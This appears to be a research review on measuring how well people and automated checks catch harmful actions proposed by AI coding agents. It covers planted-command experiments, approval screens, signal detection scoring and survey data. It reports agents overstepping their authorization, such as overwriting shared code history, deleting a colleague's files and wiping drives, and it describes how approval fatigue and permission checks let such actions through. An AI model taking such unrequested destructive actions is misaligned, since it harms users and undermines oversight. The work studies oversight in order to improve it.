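Airports test whether screeners notice threats that rarely occur by planting fake ones in their everyday work. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener detects the threat, the system immediately tells them that it was a test image. Managers use the results to monitor each screener, and screeners who fall below a set standard in a month have to take remedial training. Many countries require airports to use the system, according to Becker and colleagues.

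These images might also keep screeners attentive. Becker and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among 12 letters, most of them Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials had a T. In one block, the students also did 50 extra trials that ended by showing them where the T was, if there was one. Some students did the extra trials together in the middle of the block, and half of those trials had a T. For the other students, the extra trials were scattered throughout the block and all had a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in ordinary trials than they did in a block without extra trials, and took slightly longer to answer that there was no T.

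In a second experiment, the students searched for either a T or an O. The benefit for each letter grew with the number of extra trials that contained it, so practice with one letter did little for the other. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the effect.

If this holds for approval prompts, planting harmful proposals would change the attention the test is supposed to measure. A team that plants them all the time would learn how its reviewers perform with planted proposals, which might be better than they would perform without them. But the team could not tell from planted deletions how well reviewers detect other kinds of harm.

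A permanent test also needs reliable records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that software problems and a lack of automatic uploading had prevented airports from sending all of their threat image results to the national database. GAO did not publish the screeners' scores, because the data were either sensitive or not reliable enough.

### Who reviews

Reviewers need to understand the proposals, because approving a harmful one out of ignorance looks the same in the results as approving it out of inattention. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* first had to edit a short program without the agent's help, which confirmed they knew enough Python. Li and colleagues strongly recommended their coding tasks for people with technical jobs or more than three years of coding experience. Yan excluded everyone who worked in the software industry, because the study was about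 ordinary people who use agents for email, travel and shopping. The study's results therefore apply to those people and not to programmers who approve shell commands.

Volunteers and online workers are much easier to recruit than professional reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recruited their participants through social media and note that professionals who rarely encounter violations may behave differently.

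Online studies usually exclude people who rush or answer carelessly. Yan excluded 8 of 121 people based on how long they took and how they answered the survey. Yan set these rules in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the exclusions that give the best result. But a test of attention needs to include people who click through the prompts without reading them, so excluding the hastiest people will probably make reviewers look more careful than they are.

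A cheaper option is to simulate the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a person who receives more and more of an agent's actions to check. The simulated reviewer's reliability, r, is the probability that they stop a dangerous action. It depends on how many actions they have already reviewed, ℓ, and on their capacity, C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach their capacity. Each further review then lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, reliability is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

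Turan ran this model on 125 actions by a coding agent. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked everything. The lowest share that got through was 42%, when the reviewer checked 64% of the actions and the rest went ahead automatically. Checking more than that tired the reviewer so much that more dangerous actions got through overall.

Turan states that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about people. The model does show why an evaluator should record how many prompts a reviewer has already answered. But the percentages depend on a fatigue curve that nobody has fitted to real reviewers, and real people also make mistakes when they are fresh.

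Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and asked each to judge how risky the 125 actions were. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan's own simulation relied on one person's judgment of what is harmful, and these differences are a reason to avoid that. We can't tell from them how much human reviewers would disagree.

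### What participants know

Participants who hear that a study is about safety will look for danger, and will probably refuse more proposals, both harmful and harmless. A low legitimate approval rate (the share of harmless proposals that people approve) can therefore be a sign that the study made participants suspicious. Li and colleagues gave participants no harmless tasks, so they could not check for this. They also counted "unsure" as noticing a problem, so a participant who always answered "unsure" would have scored perfectly.

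Researchers can conceal what they are measuring. Anthropic's testers knew that they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Li and colleagues used a tutorial that encouraged people to concentrate on the task. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, however, knew that their only task was to approve or refuse actions, so they probably paid more attention than people busy with their own work.

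A test can hide too much from participants, since people can't refuse something if they don't know that it breaks a rule. *Looks Fine to Me* handled this well. Its instructions didn't reveal that some of the code would contain planted faults, but they warned that code could pass the automatic checks and still be wrong, so a participant who trusted the checks completely had ignored a fair warning.

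Planted actions must also do no damage if someone approves them. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command on the screen never ran. Yan's agent had no access to real accounts. Li and colleagues gave each person a separate workspace with a simulated email program. Threat image projection is also harmless, because the gun appears only in the image of the bag.

Participants normally agree to take part after learning what a study involves, which is a problem if that knowledge would spoil the result. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the value of the research justifies it and no honest method would work. Researchers must explain the deception to participants, preferably as soon as each person finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and must let them withdraw their data. In this kind of study, researchers should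 also explain that nothing dangerous happened, because someone who approved a destructive command may believe they caused real damage.

The published studies vary in how much they report about ethics review, consent and debriefing. Li and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and informed consent, and *Looks Fine to Me* also reports both. Yan had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal review. Participants still gave consent, and Yan told them on the consent form that they could stop at any time by closing the page. Anthropic describes what it withheld from its testers but does not mention a debriefing.

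### What reviewers have to lose

Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants worked in environments built for the studies, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Someone who approves a bad command in their own project may lose a week of work, so they have more reason to read carefully. The results may therefore overstate how often real users approve harmful actions.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because refusing has no consequences for participants in most experiments either. A programmer who refuses a command they need has to find another way to finish the job, whereas a volunteer just moves on to the next item. Offering money may not solve the problem, since the small bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment made no meaningful difference.

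Records of real work avoid both problems because users have something to lose whichever way they decide. Anthropic supplemented its experiment with sessions from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. But nobody had planted harmful actions in those sessions, so a model had to judge which actions were harmful and whether the user had asked for them. The customers had also chosen whether to approve commands manually, and those who did may have had different projects or habits from those who did not.

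### What to compare reviewers with

An unsafe approval rate of 30% could be good or bad, depending on how hard the proposals were to judge. Researchers therefore need something to compare it with, and the right comparison depends on what they want to explain.

Researchers can test whether a screen helps reviewers by comparing it with another screen. Hossain and colleagues designed two of their four screens to contain identical facts. One listed the events in order, and the other connected them to show what the proposed action would do. Any difference in results between those two must come from how the facts are presented or from chance. If the better screen had also contained more information, the researchers could not have told whether the presentation or the extra information made the difference.

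Yan compared three complete ways of giving permission that differed in several respects at once, so the comparison can show which one works best but not which feature is responsible. The assignment of participants was also not entirely random. Yan's software assigned people at random at first, but Yan later recruited more people only for the group that set rules in advance, because it was smaller than the others. Yan also reports the results for the original random sample, so readers can check whether the later recruits changed the results.

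Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning, the weakest of which was a notice at the start. Every group received a warning, so the study can't show the effect of a warning compared with none. The paper also gives conflicting group sizes, with 101, 103 and 99 people in the description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

A company that wants to replace human approval needs to compare people with the replacement. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands that the testers saw, so neither had an easier set. The evaluator also has to compare how many harmless commands people and the replacement refuse.

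If an agent recommends a choice, researchers can also compare it with a human adviser. Greubel and colleagues tested a chatbot that promoted the better fund, a chatbot that promoted the worse one, and human advisers who had an incentive to persuade. By including human advisers, researchers can tell whether an AI system misleads people more easily than a person would, or whether people would have followed anyone who argued for the worse fund.

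## Scoring reviewers: harmful proposals approved and good ones refused

If a test counted only harmful proposals, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score without reading any prompts. Researchers therefore report both the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate. Combining the two into a percentage of correct decisions can still be misleading. If 1% of proposals are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

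The harmless proposals also have to be hard enough to judge. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that when a test asks people to correct an AI system's work, counting only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. They recommend including statements that are surprising but true. The equivalent in an approval test is a harmless command that looks alarming. Turan's set of 125 agent actions has 12 of these, including one that deletes a folder of downloaded packages, which a programmer can download again. Without such cases, a reviewer could score well by refusing whatever looks alarming.

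### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues report how often people approved harmful proposals and refused harmless ones on four approval screens. They assigned 20 of their 80 volunteers to each screen, but do not say whether assignment was random. After two practice decisions, each person judged six harmful and six harmless proposals involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. The agent took up to 12 steps before making a proposal. A session took about 20 minutes.

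The first screen, a plain prompt, showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third, a chronological log, also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done.

The last screen, which the researchers call a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It displayed the user's instructions verbatim at the top and the effect of the action just above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the user's rule.

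With the plain prompt, reviewers approved 66 of 120 harmful proposals. The number fell to 52 with the exact details, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger. Approvals of harmless proposals also fell, from 110 of 120 to 108, 105 and 103. Most of the drop in harmful approvals came from showing reviewers more information, and a smaller part from organising it.

The ledger did not help with every kind of harm. When reviewers needed to know about earlier steps to recognise a violation, they approved 22 of 80 harmful proposals with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. But when the violation involved a dependency across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to convey such a dependency.

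### Sensitivity and bias

Reviewers with the ledger refused more harmful proposals, but also more harmless ones. They may have become better at telling the two apart, or just more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI output.

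The theory assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that the reviewer refuses when this impression passes a threshold. Harmful proposals give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Researchers then calculate two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

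c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H, the catch rate, is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses, and F is the share of harmless proposals they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who refuses the same share of both groups. The bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. Here c is positive if the reviewer leans towards approving and negative if they lean towards refusing. The sign depends on what researchers count as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means a person tends to accept the AI's advice.

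With the plain prompt, reviewers refused 54 of 120 harmful proposals and 10 of 120 harmless ones, so H is 0.45 and F is 0.083. The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383, which give a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.75. The same calculation for all four screens gives:

| Screen | Harmful proposals refused | Harmless proposals refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
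| Exact details | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

On this model, reviewers with the ledger were better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones (sensitivity) and had lost most of their bias towards approving. The change in bias explains more of the fall in unsafe approvals than the change in sensitivity does. If only the bias had changed, reviewers would have refused 67% of harmful proposals and 21% of harmless ones. If only the sensitivity had changed, they would have refused 55% and 5%.

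The change in bias is also more certain. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval for the rise in d′ runs from about zero to 1.1. The interval for the fall in c runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

However, reviewers can get a high c without being inclined to approve. They could recognise two-thirds of the harmful proposals only from earlier steps, which the plain prompt did not show. A reviewer who caught every visible violation and saw nothing wrong with the other proposals would also get a high c. The model uses a single bell curve for all harmful proposals, which fits poorly when only some of the harm is visible.

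Measuring sensitivity and bias separately can still reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their bias score (c) was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. People who could use the AI to explore the evidence, but got no recommendation, showed no significant shift. These were word puzzles, but two approval screens could likewise produce the same accuracy with a different mix of errors.

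Neither number works well when one person judges only a few proposals. Someone who refuses all six harmful proposals has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. Peh and colleagues describe a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of proposals, so six out of six becomes 6.5 ÷ 7, or 0.93. With this correction, the highest possible d′ on Hossain and colleagues' 12 proposals is 2.93, which a reviewer would get by judging all of them correctly.

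The figures in the table avoid this problem by pooling 20 people for each screen, but pooling usually understates d′ when some reviewers are strict and others lenient.

### Repeated decisions by the same people

Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions from only 80 people. Someone who approves one prompt without reading it will probably do the same with the next, so a second decision from the same person adds less information than a decision from someone new. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, compares this to measuring one person's height ten times, which gives no more information about a population's average height than measuring it once.

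The loss depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 0 if decisions by the same person are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 if each person always decides the same way. With m decisions per person, researchers estimate the loss as follows:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

effective sample size = number of decisions ÷ design effect

*A longitudinal cohort study of soil-transmitted helminth infections* applies this to 880 children who each took a cognitive test four times. With an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so the 3,520 scores carry as much information as 2,200 independent ones. At the same ICC, Hossain and colleagues' 960 decisions would be equivalent to 300 independent ones, though the actual ICC for those decisions could be higher or lower.

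Ignoring the problem can produce false findings. In Lazic's example, which has ten observations in each of two groups and an ICC of 0.3, a standard test would find a difference 37% of the time when none exists, instead of the intended 5%.

Many people also judge the same proposal, so if one scenario is unusually confusing, many of them will get it wrong for the same reason. The usual solution is a mixed-effects model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) explains that this kind of model accounts for repeated answers from the same person or to the same item. Hossain and colleagues used one with a separate baseline for each participant and each scenario. They also adjusted for the type of task, the number of steps and the order of the proposals.

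After this adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have helped a lot, made no difference or done slight harm. The interval is wide mainly because the study was too small to measure a difference of ten approvals precisely. Repeated decisions add little to the uncertainty, since a calculation that treats all the decisions as independent gives almost the same interval, from 19.7 points lower to 3.0 points higher.

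The effect on useful work is also unclear. Reviewers' approval rate for harmless proposals was 1.7 points lower with the ledger than with the log, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a drop of more than five points.

The 31-point gap between the plain prompt and the ledger is much better supported. Even if repetition halved the effective sample, the interval would run from about 14 to 47 points.

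Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis (publish a plan for it before collecting the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. This matters because they measured many outcomes and several kinds of violation, so some differences will look impressive by chance. The participants were unpaid volunteers, who may have been more interested in the subject than most users of agents.

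The adjustment for order does not show how reviewers would behave after weeks with the same screen. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which algorithms helped people decide, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They distinguish a tool's immediate effect, on first use, from its habituation effect, which is the difference in results between someone who has had the tool all along and someone who has only just received it. A test with 12 decisions mostly measures the immediate effect. The ledger's statement might work well on the first day, but reviewers might be clicking past it by the hundredth.

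### When harm is rare

Half of the proposals in the study were harmful, so most refusals were correct. With the plain prompt, reviewers refused 64 proposals, of which 54, or 84%, were harmful. This share depends on the base rate, p:

share of refusals that are correct = H × p ÷ [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

If one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 proposals would include 100 harmful ones. At the refusal rates measured in the study, reviewers with the plain prompt would refuse 45 of those and 8,325 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.5% of their refusals would be correct.

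With the ledger, reviewers would refuse 76 of the 100 harmful proposals but also about 14,150 harmless ones, so again about 0.5% of refusals would be correct. The ledger stops more harm, but needless refusals rise in about the same proportion, because on both screens reviewers were a little over five times as likely to refuse a harmful proposal as a harmless one.

In practice, the shares would fall, because people who rarely see harmful proposals tend to refuse fewer proposals of either kind. But for half of the refusals to be correct when reviewers catch 45% of harmful proposals, the share of harmless proposals they refuse would have to fall far, to about one in 2,200.

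A low share of correct refusals is not necessarily bad, since a harmful approval usually costs far more than a needless refusal. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. If we count only the costs of mistakes, it becomes:

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a harmful approval]

A reviewer should refuse when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful proposal as from a harmless one.

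In a simulation of an automated guard, Turan weighted the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting, β is 0.02 if half of the proposals are harmful, so reviewers should refuse on the slightest suspicion. If one in 1,000 is harmful, β is about 20. With the ledger's d′ of 1.77, reviewers using that higher β would refuse only 0.5% of harmless proposals but approve 79% of harmful ones.

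If a harmful approval were instead 5,000 times as bad, reviewers should refuse 96% of harmful proposals and about half of the harmless ones. A company would probably find either result unacceptable. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires reviewers who are better at telling the proposals apart or who have better information.

### Confidence, time and workload

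Hossain and colleagues also measured how well people understood the proposals, how confident they were, how long they took and how demanding they found the task.

| Screen | Comprehension | Brier score | Median decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.1% | 0.210 | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 67.9% | 0.187 | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 76.7% | 0.164 | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
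| Ledger | 81.7% | 0.143 | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Judging by their comprehension scores, people with the plain prompt often did not understand what they were approving. This suggests that missing information, and not just carelessness, led to some of their mistakes.

**Confidence.** The Brier score compares people's confidence with their results:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability a person gives that their decision is correct, and y is 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

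Confidence matters because a reviewer who is unsure can stop and investigate, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to. Hossain and colleagues interpret the ledger's lower Brier score as better calibration, meaning that people's confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But Hoessly (2025) warns in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a low score does not establish good calibration.

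The score also depends on how often people are right. With the log, 77.5% of decisions were correct. If everyone had reported 77.5% confidence every time, they would have scored 0.174 without knowing which decisions were wrong. For the ledger, where 80.8% were correct, the equivalent is 0.155. The actual scores were only slightly better, at 0.164 for the log and 0.143 for the ledger. Nearly all of the ledger's advantage therefore comes from more correct decisions, and there is little sign that people got better at recognising their own mistakes.

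Researchers can examine this directly by splitting the score into parts, as *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes. One part measures calibration, and another, called resolution, is larger when people are right more often on the decisions they feel sure about. Hossain and colleagues report only the total score.

Very fast approvals can reveal that people are not reading what they approve. Peh and colleagues record decision time but leave it out of the score, because someone who passes on an AI system's work without reading it will always be fastest.

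A test that measures only how fast reviewers find errors can favour a display that doesn't make them meaningfully more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check answers from an agent in Microsoft's Magentic-UI, using either its usual record of steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the new display, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error with the new display, they were more confident that the agent was right.

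Hossain and colleagues measured workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate the demands of a task, such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. People rated the ledger and the log about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the plain prompt. The ledger also took about twice as long as the plain prompt, which would mean roughly 55 minutes of reviewing a day instead of 27 for someone who answers 100 prompts. Volunteers can keep up that effort for 12 decisions, but a programmer with their own work to finish may stop reading long before the 100th prompt.

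## Approval prompts: one harmful command among many routine ones

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts of a coding session. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded whether they approved the dangerous command.

According to Anthropic, the testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many people the sampling error is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

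| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using these testers as a second safeguard behind the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The same features probably made those commands hard for both the check and people to recognise.

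Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, both catch rates could depend heavily on which ones it chose. A check that always missed one particular command out of nine would score about the same as a check that missed one in nine at random.

It is also unclear how much the participants knew, because Anthropic's text calls them professional testers while a chart caption calls them developers. Some of the 910 approvals could therefore be due to ignorance rather than inattention.

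### Early and late in a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The check caught the same share regardless of session length.

The drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands. If they had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved the other 874. Turan's simulated reviewer made no mistakes until it reached its capacity, but the real testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, perhaps because they had learned to click through prompts long before the study.

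Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the early and late groups. If the late group had only 100 people, the confidence interval around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%, so the drop would probably still be real. The cause is less clear. Testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts had good reason to expect another harmless one, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts in a session, so the late group could contain a larger share of careless people. The figures would then exaggerate how much any one person's attention declined.

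### Obvious danger and unstated limits

The experiment does not show how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many harmless actions the check would have blocked. Without these rates, it is unclear how well either one distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones. If testers also refused 13% of the ordinary prompts, their 143 refusals of the dangerous command would not be evidence that anyone had noticed the danger. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command, so at least some of them were reading the prompts.

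In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review), and the agent tried to overwrite the history of the shared code. This action was related to the request, but the user had never asked for it.

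The person who made a request is usually the best judge of what they meant it to cover. Testers in the experiment had little chance to use that advantage, because the project was not theirs and the commands were clearly dangerous. Those commands also suited the check, which Anthropic designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. So we can't assume that the check would beat people by as much when the harm depends on what the user meant.

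*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the check missed most of the overreaching actions in a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand.

To find out why, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later gave the same tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files, to three commercial agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted limits and blocked 19 of 52 that were within them. It blocked forbidden actions only slightly more often than permitted ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

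Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted but didn't say to delete only their own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved it. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rate of Claude Code's check on its 24 forbidden actions fell to 8%, and the check blocked far fewer permitted actions.

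A user who knows that the other files belong to a colleague doesn't need a written rule. But that knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt and the prompt shows whose files the agent wants to delete. Neither study tested people on these tasks, so we don't know whether they would have done better than the check.

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which limits how much that interest could affect the counting, but Anthropic still chose what to test and what to report. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour and thinks the check is the better option, but notes that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation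 of the announcement's separate claim that the check protects users against prompt injection.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This rate does not show whether they refuse the harmful ones. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were harmful, the 30 that users refuse could include all 10 or none.

Harmful prompts may well be rarer than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify almost a million actions that agents had taken through the company's API, and the model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. This suggests that a careful reviewer would approve nearly everything, although the figure is not an estimate of harm, since an ordinary email to a customer is irreversible and some reversible actions do damage.

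Automated reviewers also approve most actions. OpenAI uses a model to review its coding agent's requests to take actions outside a restricted environment, and the model approves around 99% of them, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of inattention. The experiment is much better evidence, because everyone who approved the planted command was wrong to do so.

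The 97% also leaves out actions that users are never asked to approve. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips almost all prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. About half of command-line users have written rules that automatically allow some shell commands, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

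Users who turn off the prompts may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

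That may be a sensible way to keep the agent on course, but it offers little protection against a single destructive command, which can finish before anyone reacts. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), rather than for safety.

Users reject 39% of plans, but safety is probably not the main reason for this either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. Of these, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

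### Harm in flagged sessions

Alongside its experiment, Anthropic examined customer sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

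These outcomes matter more than answers to a planted prompt, but users had chosen whether to approve actions manually. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users were already choosing it for such work in May and June, the agent in those sessions had more opportunity to do serious damage, regardless of who was checking it. But manual approval was the default at the time, so many of those sessions may have involved ordinary work.

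The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 500 automated ones. At Anthropic's rates, about 6 manual sessions and 12 automated ones would contain serious harm. The automated check would have the lower percentage but twice as many harmful sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so readers cannot tell from the figures which kind was safer overall. The figures still show that people let some seriously harmful actions through in real work.

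### Developers on their own habits

Two surveys asked people who use agents in their own work, where a bad approval can do real damage, how they handle approval prompts.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure is high partly because it counts anyone who said yes for any of the seven. The share for each kind was lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

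Having more at stake did not seem to make people more careful. For six of the seven kinds of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, two factors that might lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more actions.

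Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. A developer can reasonably feel responsible for the code, since colleagues will see it and it will stay in the product, but hardly notice the commands the agent ran while writing it.

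For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

People also said they check riskier requests more carefully. More than three-quarters reported doing so when the agent asked to write or delete something or gain higher privileges. One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's C drive. This person asks the agent to justify deletions and prefers to carry out the justified ones by hand.

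These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%. Perhaps people are more careful in their own projects, and 30.8% said they take more care at work than on personal projects. But they may also overestimate how closely they read, since someone who clicks through a prompt by habit is unlikely to remember it. Salerno and colleagues similarly think that more practitioners have probably become less careful than said so. The surveys make it likely that inattentive approval also happens in real projects, but we can't determine from them what share of dangerous commands people would catch there.

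### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Some cases in which people failed to stop a harmful action appear in public complaints. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 products. Most were bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. In 158 reports, somebody had suffered harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

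The harm was often serious. Agents wiped whole drives, overwrote source files and leaked passwords. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss. People who lose everything are probably more likely to complain in public, so these reports are weak evidence of how bad a typical mistake is.

The researchers looked for causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review, and a report could have several causes. Review by the user was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had chosen a setting that allows everything without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this choice to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

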